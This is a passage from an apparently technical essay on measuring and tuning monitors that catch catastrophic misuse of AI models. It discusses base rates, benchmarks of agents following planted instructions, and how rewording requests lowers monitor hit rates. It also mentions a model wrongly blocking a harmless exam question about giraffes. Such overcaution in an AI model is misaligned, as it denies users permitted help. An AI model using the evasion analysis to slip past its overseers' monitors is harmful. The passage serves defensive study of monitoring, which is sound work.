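Wald's test requires two things that an AI company lacks. The first is knowledge of how probable each observation is from a harmful source and from a harmless one. Even Jung and colleagues, who had plenty of scanners in their logs, had to classify many of the sources themselves, by reasoning they described as "nearly circular". The second is independent observations. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for treating a whole interaction as the unit, because users adapt each prompt to earlier replies. Twenty questions about the same virus may therefore provide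 little more evidence than one.

Newer methods relax these requirements. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a test that compares how probable the entire sequence of scores is under each hypothesis. If the test raises an alarm only when the ratio of these probabilities reaches 1,000, at most 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations will ever trigger it, however long they run. This guarantee depends only on the scores of harmless conversations, which an operator can study. A bad guess about attackers' scores lowers the hit rate but does not change the false-alarm limit.

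A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, suits an account that starts out harmless and later changes. *SafeDream* (2026) applies one to conversations that build gradually toward a jailbreak. After each turn, it subtracts the average score of harmless conversations from the new score and adds the difference to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it would become negative. If the scores for five turns differ from the average by +1, −1, +3, +2 and +4, the total goes 1, 0, 3, 5, 9 and crosses an alarm threshold of 8 on the fifth turn. In long conversations, subtracting somewhat more than the harmless average is safer, because random variation would otherwise eventually push the total over the threshold.

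The chart needs a reliable baseline of normal behavior. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes the classic versions as impractical for AI-generated text because they assume that the operator knows how the data were distributed before the change. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of a CUSUM rule on a different problem, the decline in a model's answers over a long dialogue. The rule was tuned on one model and applied unchanged to two others, where it detected 6 of 18 declining dialogues for one and 1 of 18 for the other. The decline also began on the first turn, so there was no normal period for comparison. An account opened to plan an attack would also lack one.

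Repeatedly checking a stream with an ordinary statistical test is worse than either method, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each message does. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test repeated at every observation raised false alarms on 67% to 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for a test designed for continuous checking.

The operator also has to decide how soon to act on a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a company should wait after an intrusion signal, given that few users are hackers. Waiting brings in more evidence but gives a real hacker more time. In simulations, a simplified version of the policy did better than acting after a fixed number of signals. To calculate the best delay, the operator needs the base rate, the detector's error rates and the cost of each outcome. An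 AI company can wait a week before closing an account, but delay is unsuitable when an answer could supply the missing step of a weapon, because the company cannot take the answer back.

### Flags that miss the harm window

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) makes timing part of the definition of a hit. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, including some in which a user has split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and others in which the agent reads planted instructions. The harm window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it takes the step that achieves the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

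The team tested 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. The table gives results for four of them, all using the language model Gemma 4 26B.

| What the monitor does | Split requests: AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag in the window | Planted instructions: AUC | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
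| Reads everything, rates the overall intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | no usable threshold |
| Reads everything, rates the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Extracts suspicious passages, then rates them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

Judging the agent's actions worked on both kinds of attack, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.99, while judging the intent of the tasks did no better than chance on planted instructions. But even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window only half the time on split requests.

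Nearly all of the badly timed flags were early, and an early flag can still prevent the harm. For someone guarding against mass casualties, the 94% in the third row is therefore closer to the relevant figure than the 43%. The low timing scores mainly show that monitors interrupt people before there is much to justify it. Of 21 early flags the team inspected, most concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful at all. The scores also depend on where the window opens, and opening it four messages sooner raised them by 14 to 27 percentage points.

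Other features of the benchmark make the results look better than they would in use. Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold on the transcripts they used for scoring. Choosing it on separate transcripts lowered the timing scores on split requests by about 12 points. A false-alarm rate of 10% is also far too high for a large service. A single language model wrote all the agents' messages, so real traffic may be harder.

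The benchmark also includes transcripts in which the agent refuses the harmful request. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most of the monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts. Pramod and colleagues count those flags as false, since the agent did nothing harmful. A company looking for dangerous users might count them as hits, since the user asked for something harmful. The same flags therefore produce different false-alarm rates, depending on whether an event is defined as a harmful act by the AI or a harmful aim held by the user.

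### When attackers and researchers send the same text

The text of a request may not reveal the sender's intent. Suppose that 10,000 researchers and one attacker send an AI model the same question. A classifier that reads only the question gives all 10,001 senders the same score, so any threshold flags either all of them or none. Within this group, the attacker and each researcher are equally likely to send this text, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability that a given sender is the attacker stays at 1 in 10,001.

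Improving the classifier cannot raise that figure. Gao proves more generally that a score cannot contain more information about the outcome than the data it is computed from. This also applies to activation probes, because the model computes its internal states from the text. For any text, the highest justified probability of misuse is the share of harmful senders among everyone who would send it.

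Legitimate and malicious requests are rarely identical word for word, but many come close. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask AI models about security, found borderline cases in which attackers' and defenders' questions looked alike. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might well ask it, but so might someone who wanted a virus to escape those antibodies.

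Classifier error is a separate problem from text that doesn't reveal intent, although both produce false flags. When Claude Fable 5 blocked an exam question about giraffes, the text was enough to show that the question was harmless, and a better classifier could have recognized this. One way to tell the two problems apart is to give experts the flagged texts with no information about the senders. If the experts can reliably separate the dangerous requests from the rest, the false flags are classifier errors, but if they can't, more training is unlikely to help.

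Benchmarks can hide the limit that unknown intent places on a classifier's accuracy. If annotators decide from the text alone whether a request is harmful, the text determines the label, so a classifier can score 100%. That score measures agreement with the annotators, who didn't know who was asking.

A probability of 1 in 10,001 is still about 1,000 times higher than a base rate of 1 in 10 million, so the text is strong evidence of misuse. Under the invented costs in the previous section, refusing a request was worthwhile when the probability of misuse was above 1 in 3.3 million, and closing an account when it was above 1 in 1,000, so the operator should refuse all 10,001 requests and close no accounts. That protects the public, but it denies 10,000 researchers an answer they could have used well.

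### What outside information adds, and what it costs

To do better, the operator needs evidence that distinguishes the attacker from the researchers. Suppose that 9,000 of the researchers hold a biosafety certificate and the attacker doesn't. Among the senders without one, the probability rises to 1 in 1,001. If the attacker has also bought equipment that only 1 in 100 of the remaining researchers owns, ten researchers and the attacker are left, and the probability is 1 in 11. Under the same invented costs, that justifies closing the account and is borderline for a report to the authorities.

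The 1 in 100 has to be the rate among researchers who ask this sort of question. Hardly anyone in the general public buys laboratory equipment, so using the rate for the public would make the purchase look far more incriminating than it is.

Each source of information reduces users' privacy to some degree. Wybitul proposes requiring verified credentials for access to sensitive topics, and estimates that an identity check costs less than $2 per user and that even a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But the system would link people's real names to their questions, which creates risks of surveillance and leaks. It could also shut out legitimate researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates.

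An account's history is easier to obtain, since the company already has it unless it has promised to delete it. Using it means keeping everyone's conversations for longer, including those about illness, work or family. History is also weaker evidence than a certificate, because users can fabricate any context they supply in a chat, as Wybitul notes, and a new account has no history.

Purchases are harder to fake, but suppliers and banks hold those records, not AI companies. Sharing them would expose the buying habits of thousands of innocent people for each attacker. If the operator in the example checks certificates first, it needs purchase records for 1,001 people instead of 10,001, but 1,000 of them are still innocent.

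## Estimating error rates and base rates without observed cases

Most of the calculations so far took the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate as given. An operator starts with none of them. It can observe only the share of traffic that the monitor flags, which combines all three:

flag rate = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

The flag rate alone cannot determine the base rate, the hit rate and the false-positive rate. Suppose a monitor flags 0.05% of a billion conversations a day. Even if its operator knew that the hit rate was 95%, all of the following base rates would fit.

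| Base rate | True flags a day | False-alarm rate that brings the total to 500,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05000% |
| 1 in 10 million | 95 | 0.04999% |
| 1 in 1 million | 950 | 0.04991% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,500 | 0.04905% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95,000 | 0.04050% |
| 1 in 1,900 | 500,000 | 0 |

The false-alarm rates in the top three rows differ by less than 0.2%. Chance alone can hide the smaller differences. When 500,000 false flags are expected each day, the count typically varies by about 700 in either direction, several times the 95 true flags in the second row. Exam seasons and school holidays would change the count much more.

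### Working backward from the flag rate

Epidemiologists have a standard method for getting from the share of positive tests to the share of people who are ill. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, rearranges the equation above:

base rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Estimating a base rate by correcting the share of positive tests for the test's error rates works well for common diseases. If 12% of people test positive, and the test has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, then about 8.2% of people have the disease. If the false-alarm rate were 4.5%, the estimate would rise only to 8.8%.

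When misuse is rare, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the true base rate is 1 in 10 million, and the operator measures the false-alarm rate on 10 million conversations known to be harmless. The monitor should flag about 5,000 of them, but the count will be off by 100 or more about one time in six. A count of 4,900 gives an estimated base rate of 1 in 95,000, about a hundred times too high. A count of 5,100 gives a negative base rate. The operator would need about 50 billion harmless conversations to bring the standard error down to 1 in 10 million, which is still as large as the base rate. Errors in the hit rate matter far less, since halving that rate only doubles the estimate.

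Changes in a rate are easier to interpret than its level, because a constant false-alarm rate cancels out in a comparison between periods or models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes such a comparison. The company replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used an automatic grader to count replies that broke its rules. For harassment, the estimate was 8.6 turns in 100,000. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless turn in 11,600 would produce that figure even if no reply was harassing. OpenAI concedes that the labels may be imprecise "especially for low prevalence behaviors", so it ran the same replay with the previous model and compared the results.

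Comparing flag counts helps with events that occur several times in 100,000 turns, but catastrophic misuse is too rare for this method. If harmful conversations in the running example doubled from 100 to 200 a day, the operator would need about 440 days of traffic before the increase and another 440 after it to detect the change in the number of flags. The false-alarm rate would also have to stay constant throughout.

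### Checking flagged and unflagged conversations

Reading the flags provides more information than counting them. If reviewers read all 500,000 flags without making a mistake, they would find the 95 true ones. Dividing 95 by the total traffic gives the base rate multiplied by the hit rate, but not either rate separately. There may have been 100 harmful conversations, of which the monitor caught 95%, or 1,000, of which it caught 9.5%. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly confirm 1 in 1,000 of the false flags, they add about 500 false cases to the 95 real ones.

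Finding the misses requires reading conversations that the monitor did not flag. At a base rate of 1 in 10 million, a million unflagged conversations would contain, on average, about 0.1 harmful ones if the monitor caught nothing and 0.005 if it caught 95%. Reviewers would probably find none in either case, so they couldn't tell from the result whether the monitor catches 95% of harmful conversations or none. Reading the sample would take one person about 45 years at five minutes a conversation.

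Checking flagged items more thoroughly than unflagged ones also distorts the hit rate, which medical researchers call verification bias. Suppose 1,000 patients take a test that catches 80 of the 100 who are ill and raises 90 false alarms. Doctors then definitively examine all 170 patients who tested positive, but only 83 of the 830 who tested negative. They find 80 ill patients among the positives and 2 among the negatives, so the test seems to have caught 80 of 82, or 98%, when its true hit rate is 80%.

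Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. Because one in ten patients with a negative result was examined, their method multiplies the 2 ill patients found in that group by ten and recovers the true hit rate of 80%. The method assumes that the decision to examine someone depends only on the test result and other recorded facts. It also needs enough ill patients among those examined after a negative result to give a stable estimate.

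An AI company has far too few cases of catastrophic misuse to estimate its monitor's hit rate reliably by reviewing a sample of conversations. Suppose the monitor correctly flags 100 harmful conversations and leaves a billion conversations unflagged. If reviewers checked every flag and a random million of the unflagged conversations, they would have to multiply each miss they found by about 1,000. They would most likely find no misses and estimate a hit rate of 100%. A single miss would lower the estimate to 9%, and so would a single harmless conversation mislabeled as harmful. If reviewers mislabeled just 1 in 100,000 harmless conversations this way, they would report about ten misses, and the estimate would fall below 1%.

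The operator can improve its chances of finding missed cases by sampling mostly from conversations that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Under the normal curves used earlier, about nine tenths of the missed conversations score in the top 1% of traffic, so sampling there finds them about 90 times as often as sampling at random. Even so, only about 1 in 2 million of those conversations would be harmful. The most worrying misses may also be the ones that the monitor scored as completely innocent, which this method would rarely sample.

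Cases discovered independently of the monitor, such as through a police investigation, are much more informative. If a company found 20 such cases in its logs and the monitor had flagged 19 of them, the estimated hit rate would be 95%, with a confidence interval from about 75% to almost 100%. The estimate would be too high if the police tend to catch the same careless people that the monitor does. This method also requires waiting for cases of catastrophic misuse to occur, which no operator wants to do.

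### How many test cases are enough

Because real cases are so scarce, operators measure the hit rate on test cases. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If a monitor's miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives, approximately,

highest plausible miss rate = 3 / n

If a monitor catches all of 300 test cases, its operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applies to false alarms on harmless items.

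| Claim, with 95% confidence | Test items needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5% | 60 harmful |
| Miss rate below 1% | 300 harmful |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 3,000 harmful |
| False-alarm rate below 0.05% | 6,000 harmless |
| False-alarm rate below 1 in 10 million | 30 million harmless |

If the 30 million conversations in the last row came from ordinary traffic with a base rate of 1 in 10 million, about three would be harmful, and any of those that the monitor flagged would look like false alarms.

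The rule also assumes the test cases are independent examples of the misuse the operator wants to catch. Three hundred rewordings of one request provide little more evidence than a single request. A larger test set reduces the uncertainty from chance, but it can't correct for cases that are unlike real misuse.

### Substitutes for real misuse

A language model can write thousands of synthetic test cases, including plots that nobody has attempted, but the cases tend to share that model's style and assumptions. Red-team cases come from people whom a company asks to extract dangerous information. These cases are usually more inventive, but specialists on a short contract don't have the same goals as a real plotter or make the same mistakes.

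Operators can also plant test cases in live traffic without warning the reviewers, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of baggage. This tests the whole process, including whether a component has stopped working and whether tired reviewers still notice a dangerous conversation. However, someone has to write the cases, so they may be as unrealistic as those in any other test.

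All these substitutes are better at showing that a monitor is bad than at proving that it is good. If a monitor misses a realistic request, its operator has found a gap that can be fixed, but even a monitor that catches every request in the test may have gaps that nobody thought to test.

OpenAI (2025) reported a hit rate of 98.7% for the monitor that screened its o3 and o4-mini models for biological and chemical risks. In about 1,000 hours of work, red-teamers produced 309 conversations that they considered unsafe. The company then ran a simulation and found that the monitor would have failed to block four of them. Allowing only for chance, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.3%, and the range would be wider if red-teamers had reused the same tricks.

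That is a good result on a difficult set, but OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that blocked every conversation would have scored 100%. OpenAI also acknowledged that the test did not simulate attackers who try something new after a block, and said it relied on human monitoring to deal with them.

Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported a hit rate of 83.8% for a monitor with a similar task. The lower rate may reflect a harder test set rather than a worse monitor. The new set included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, along with borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk research, all labeled by biology experts. Such a set probably understates the hit rate on ordinary attempts.

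OpenAI also reported that 64.7% of the monitor's flags on this set were correct. Converting this to a false-alarm rate requires knowing what share of the cases were harmful. The monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless cases if half the set was harmful, and about 5% if a tenth was. Either figure would overstate false alarms in ordinary traffic, where few conversations are borderline.

The system's first stage, which only decides whether a conversation is about biology, was easier to test because biology is a common topic. It caught 96.0% of the biology content in a set that resembled production traffic. But that average includes homework and medical questions, and the classifier may miss a larger share of disguised questions from someone planning an attack.

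For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested its monitors on a mixture of cases from production traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the monitors to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior it had not seen in production. The hit rate was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not report the number of cases, the share from each source, or a false-alarm rate.

The proportions of synthetic and real cases in the set could greatly affect the measured hit rate. If a monitor catches 99% of synthetic cases and 80% of real ones, its hit rate is 97% on a set that is nine tenths synthetic and 82% on a set that is one tenth synthetic. The real cases may also be subject to a form of verification bias. A real conversation can enter the set only after a monitor or a person has noticed it, so the set probably has too few of the real cases that are hardest to detect.

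The cybersecurity results suggest that OpenAI's two checks often miss the same cases. The hit rate was 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on the model's replies. If the misses were independent, the two checks together would catch about 95% of cases, but the overall hit rate was barely higher than the rate for replies alone. This comparison assumes that both checks covered the same cases and that the overall figure counts a hit by either one.

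According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used the same kind of mixture to test the monitors for Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its risk framework. The card also gives results from a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, which used both harmful and benign requests. The table compares these results with OpenAI's tests of the model without its monitors. The d′ values come from applying the equal-width model to the published rates.

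| Test | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, with safeguards | Refused requests that it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| | Refused benign requests | 1% | 4.7% |
| | d′ | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI, model alone | Handled severe requests safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| | Refused benign requests | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| | d′ | 3.9 | 4.9 |

SecureBio's results suggest that Astra's threshold for refusal fell without any improvement in separation, while OpenAI's suggest that separation improved. A refusal depends on more than one score, so d′ is only a rough guide. Still, whether Astra's safeguards seem better or just stricter depends on who chose the requests.

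### When a ROC curve carries over

Error rates measured on a test set where half the examples are harmful apply to traffic where misuse is rare only if each class has the same distribution of scores in both. Abbasi and colleagues applied error rates this way for a 2% attack rate.

Randomly removing nine tenths of the harmful cases from a test set leaves the ROC curve unchanged, apart from chance variation. Outside a test, however, misusers don't appear or disappear at random. Geoffrey Webb and Kai Ming Ting warned in 2005 that ROC analysis can mislead when a class contains subgroups whose frequencies change at different rates. For example, a monitor might catch 99% of crude attempts at misuse but only 50% of skilled ones, so its overall detection rate would fall if skilled attempts became a larger share of the total.

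| Harmful conversations a day, out of a billion | Base rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 crude, 20 skilled | 1 in 10 million | 89% |
| 800 crude, 20 skilled | 1 in 1.2 million | 98% |
| 8 crude, 20 skilled | 1 in 36 million | 64% |

The second row might show what happens after a news story inspires many amateurs, and the third what happens after a wave of account closures discourages them. The same monitor misses ten skilled attempts a day in every row, but its hit rate rises and falls with the base rate.

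In a reply the same year, Tom Fawcett and Peter Flach argued that Webb and Ting's concerns apply mainly when the features a classifier uses help cause the class. In other problems, the class causes the features, as when a disease causes symptoms. If an epidemic makes measles more common, each patient still has the same sort of rash, so the ROC curve should remain valid.

AI misuse resembles the second type, since a harmful purpose leads someone to write a harmful request. This supports using a ROC curve when the amount of misuse changes slightly but the misuse is otherwise similar. It gives less support for applying a curve from synthetic or red-team cases to real plotters, because the people and the texts they write are different.

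### A test on a second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues measured how badly a detector can perform when the data changes. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic records of AI agents at work, including some agents that attackers had hijacked. They tested the detectors on AgentDojo, which has recordings of real models performing other tasks. For comparison, they trained the same types of detector on part of AgentDojo and tested them on the rest.

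| Detector | AUC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo | AUC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral features, such as number of steps | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Behavioral features and tools used | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Neural network using the order of actions | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Numerical summary of each step's meaning | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Words in the record | 0.996 | 0.52 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo. At its original threshold, the detector in the second row flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so its flags had a likelihood ratio of about 1. The detector in the last row flagged nothing, so an operator who saw only its flag rate might have concluded that there were no attacks.

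That last detector is the text classifier that had learned quirks of its benchmark's data. One of its strongest clues was the text "2026", which appeared in 74% of the harmless training records but in fewer than 5% of the hijacked ones. Within AgentDojo, the detector could instead rely on five fixed phrases that appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones.

The same thing could happen to a misuse monitor if its training and test cases come from the same generator. The monitor might learn to recognize the generator's style, and a larger test set from that generator would only make the operator more confident in the monitor. Testing on attacks by human red-teamers, as Anthropic did with classifiers it had trained on synthetic examples, gives some protection against this.

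The experiment doesn't prove that detectors generally fail to transfer. AlignmentCheck, the monitor based on a language model, had an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark, though that score may be slightly inflated because its developer, Meta, had already evaluated it on AgentDojo. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, tools and definition of a hijacked session, so Abbasi and colleagues can't tell which difference caused the failure. They also studied hijacked agents rather than users with harmful aims.

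### Controlling false alarms with harmless traffic alone

An operator can still control one of the two error rates, the false-alarm rate, without seeing any harmful cases, because it nearly equals the flag rate when misuse is rare. To keep false alarms to about 0.05% of conversations, the operator can rank a recent day's scores and set the threshold so that only the top 0.05% are above it. If this produces 500,000 flags, the chance error in the rate is about 0.14% of its value.

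The operator has to repeat this as traffic changes. Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors on fields that the training data had not covered, such as medicine or coding. The detector that used behavior and tools flagged 50% to 72% of harmless sessions there. Resetting its threshold with 200 unlabeled sessions from the new field reduced this to between 22% and 31%. But the same adjustment lowered the neural network's hit rate to between 12% and 27% when attacks made up 2% of sessions.

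A rise in misses is also much harder to notice than a rise in false alarms. The detector that summarized each step's meaning originally flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions and caught about 80% of attacks. In three of the new fields, its false-alarm rate rose to between 5% and 11%, which any operator would notice from the number of flags. Its hit rate fell to 35% in banking and 62% in email, but this barely changes the number of flags if attacks are rare.

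A limit on false alarms therefore limits the burden of running a monitor but doesn't guarantee that it will catch harmful conversations. A program that flagged 1 in 2,000 conversations at random would meet the 0.05% limit and miss 99.95% of the harmful ones. Testing on harmless traffic can't distinguish that program from an excellent monitor, because both flag the same share of it.

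## What changes when misusers adapt to the monitor

People planning misuse can reword a request until it scores below the threshold, or give up and try another company's model. The number of harmful items and their scores therefore both depend on the monitor and its threshold, so the ROC curve does not stay fixed. Ordinary shifts in traffic may help or hurt a monitor, but misusers reword their requests to get past it.

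### How rewording lowers the hit rate

The monitor in the running example catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens if misusers learn to lower their scores, assuming the same normal curves. The last two columns show what it would take to catch 95% of harmful conversations again by lowering the threshold.

| Drop in harmful scores, in standard deviations | Hit rate at the old threshold | False-alarm rate needed for a 95% hit rate | Harmless conversations flagged a day at that rate |
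|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.05% | 500,000 |
| 1 | 74% | 1.1% | 11 million |
| 2 | 36% | 10% | 98 million |
| 3 | 9% | 39% | 386 million |

If the operator leaves the threshold alone, the flag count barely changes.

In the early 2000s, spammers adapted their messages to get past filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game in which a spammer incurs a penalty for each change to a message and gains if the filter lets the message through. The spammer looks for the change with the smallest penalty that will fool the filter, and makes it if the gain is larger than the penalty. In a test on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, a standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 legitimate ones. Once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed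 all 481. It still wrongly flagged only 2 legitimate messages, so tracking its false-alarm rate would not have revealed the failure.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter to counter this by factoring in, for each message, the chance that a spammer had disguised more obvious spam. It missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. However, they gave it the spammer's exact options and costs, and they concede that in practice each side could only guess at the other's. The recovery was also weaker when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. In that test, the standard filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

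When Dalvi and colleagues let spammers and a spam filter keep responding to each other, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The innocent words that spammers added became signs of spam, so the spammers stopped using them. The filter then stopped treating those words as suspicious, and the spammers went back to them. An operator who retrains a monitor only on the latest attacks could likewise make it vulnerable to old ones.

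### What misusers can't change

Disguise has limits. A spammer, for example, gains nothing by altering a message so much that it no longer sells the product. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) builds its theory around such limits. In its model, someone publishes a classifier, and the people it will be used on then decide whether changing their features is worth the effort or money. The paper's example is the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used that number to select students, parents could buy books to improve their child's chances of admission.

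Suppose a school requires families to own a certain number of books, and parents would buy up to 50 to get a child admitted. The school could raise its requirement by 50, and the same families would qualify as before, but they would all have to buy 50 books they didn't want. Similarly, a stricter AI monitor can force honest biologists to reword or explain ordinary questions. Stricter monitoring also works less well if these biologists are less willing than attackers to make that effort.

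Hardt and colleagues proved that a classifier can come close to the best possible accuracy when the costs of changing features have a simple structure, as they do with books. For costs in general, finding even an approximately optimal classifier can be computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using rough estimates of the spammers' costs. It did better than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the features only a little. A link to malware was one useful feature, because a spammer who removes the link defeats the purpose of the message.

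The closest equivalent in AI misuse is the content of the reply. A misuser can easily reword a question but still needs a useful answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports an experiment in which two methods of disguising requests and replies lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one method and 49% with the other. Evasion of this kind makes the model much less useful to an attacker, but the gap between the two methods worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

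### The base rate as a result of policy

The cost rule for setting a threshold treats the base rate as a fact for the operator to estimate. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, compared this decision-theoretic approach with a game-theoretic one, in which fraudsters respond to the detector. They found that the game-theoretic approach usually costs companies less, because the decision-theoretic one often makes the detector too strict or too lenient.

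A game shows why the base rate of misuse responds to monitoring. Suppose a user decides whether to misuse a service while the operator decides whether to investigate that user, and neither knows the other's choice. The operator loses 1 by investigating but averts a loss of 100 if the user is a misuser. A misuser gains 1 if not investigated and loses 9 if investigated.

| | User misuses the service | User is honest |
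|---|---|---|
| Operator investigates | Operator −1, user −9 | Operator −1, user 0 |
| Operator does not investigate | Operator −100, user +1 | Operator 0, user 0 |

If the operator always investigated, nobody would misuse the service, and the investigations would be a waste. If it never investigated, everybody would misuse the service, and investigating would be worthwhile again. The only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is a mixture in which neither side can do better by changing its behavior. Let q be the probability of an investigation and p the probability of misuse. Misuse and honesty are equally attractive to the user when

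(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 0, so q = 10%

Investigating and not investigating are equally good for the operator when

p × 100 = 1, so p = 1%

The base rate of 1% comes from the operator's own costs, so the operator could not have measured it before choosing a policy. Suppose misuse fell to 0.5% for a while. An operator who treated that rate as fixed would stop investigating, because each investigation would cost 1 and avert an expected loss of only 0.5. Misuse would then become profitable for everyone, and the base rate would rise sharply.

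In this game, a harsher penalty reduces investigations but not misuse. If a misuser who gets caught loses 99 instead of 9, the equilibrium rate of investigation drops from 10% to 1%, but misuse stays at 1%. Tsebelis (1990) argued that under a wide range of conditions, heavier penalties don't change how often people break the law. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reached the same result with two other models, in which penalties affected police behavior instead. By contrast, cutting the cost of an investigation from 1 to 0.1 would lower misuse to 0.1%.

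*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the payoffs depend on one another. For example, a harsher penalty makes a mistaken accusation more harmful, so the operator may have to investigate more carefully and at greater cost. In the game above, that higher cost would increase misuse.

The result also assumes that the operator cannot commit to a policy. Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007) point out in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* that an inspector who can commit to a rate slightly above the equilibrium one deters violations completely. If the operator credibly promises to investigate 11% of users, misuse has an expected payoff of −0.1 and no rational user attempts it. The operator's average cost falls from 1 per user to 0.11. A harsher penalty now helps because it lets the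 operator deter misuse with fewer investigations.

van Binsbergen and Marx also argue that an operator who moves first doesn't need game theory as such. Ordinary decision analysis gives the same answer if the operator predicts how users will react to each policy. That prediction is the hard part. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan acknowledge that the game-theoretic approach requires knowing what users gain and lose, which is harder to estimate than the frequency of fraud. For catastrophic misuse, an operator knows neither.

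Keeping the promise may be difficult too. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) discusses an inspector who uses a roulette wheel or similar device so that others can verify the probability of an inspection. In one such game, the other player always obeys the rules, but only while the inspector has inspections left. An AI company could set aside a budget for random audits and let an outsider confirm that they take place. If the audits deterred everyone, though, they would find nothing, and managers would be tempted to cut the budget.

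### Why a good deterrent produces mostly false flags

*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) adds an imperfect alarm to a similar game. With the running example's monitor and the payoffs above, the operator can give each misuser a 10% chance of getting caught by investigating only about 10.5% of flagged users and no unflagged users. The operator is willing to investigate a flag only if it has at least a 1% chance of being true. In equilibrium, misuse therefore falls until exactly 1% of flags are true, at a base rate of about 1 in 188,000.

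A better monitor would lower the base rate further but leave precision at 1%, because precision in this game depends only on the cost of an investigation and the loss it averts. A low share of true flags can therefore mean that the monitor is deterring people, that misuse was always rare, or that the monitor is poor. An operator can't tell which explanation is right from the flags alone.

A weak monitor can be worse than no monitor. If it catches fewer than 10% of misusers, investigating every flag is not enough to deter them, and the operator also has to investigate some unflagged users. Unflagged users are slightly less likely than the average user to be misusers, so misuse has to rise a little before investigating them is worthwhile. In this example, it rises from 1% to at most about 1.1%. The rise can be larger with other payoffs, and Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu conclude that a badly configured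 detector can leave a company worse off than no detector. After misusers lower their scores by three standard deviations, as in the first table of this section, the monitor catches only 9% of them, which is below the 10% threshold.

### People whom penalties don't deter

In the game, a misuser weighs a modest gain against the risk of punishment. This fits a person who wants to break the rules for profit or amusement better than one determined to carry out a mass-casualty attack. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence community that several states probably have active programs to develop biological or chemical weapons. A government program would be unlikely to stop because an AI company closed one of its accounts.

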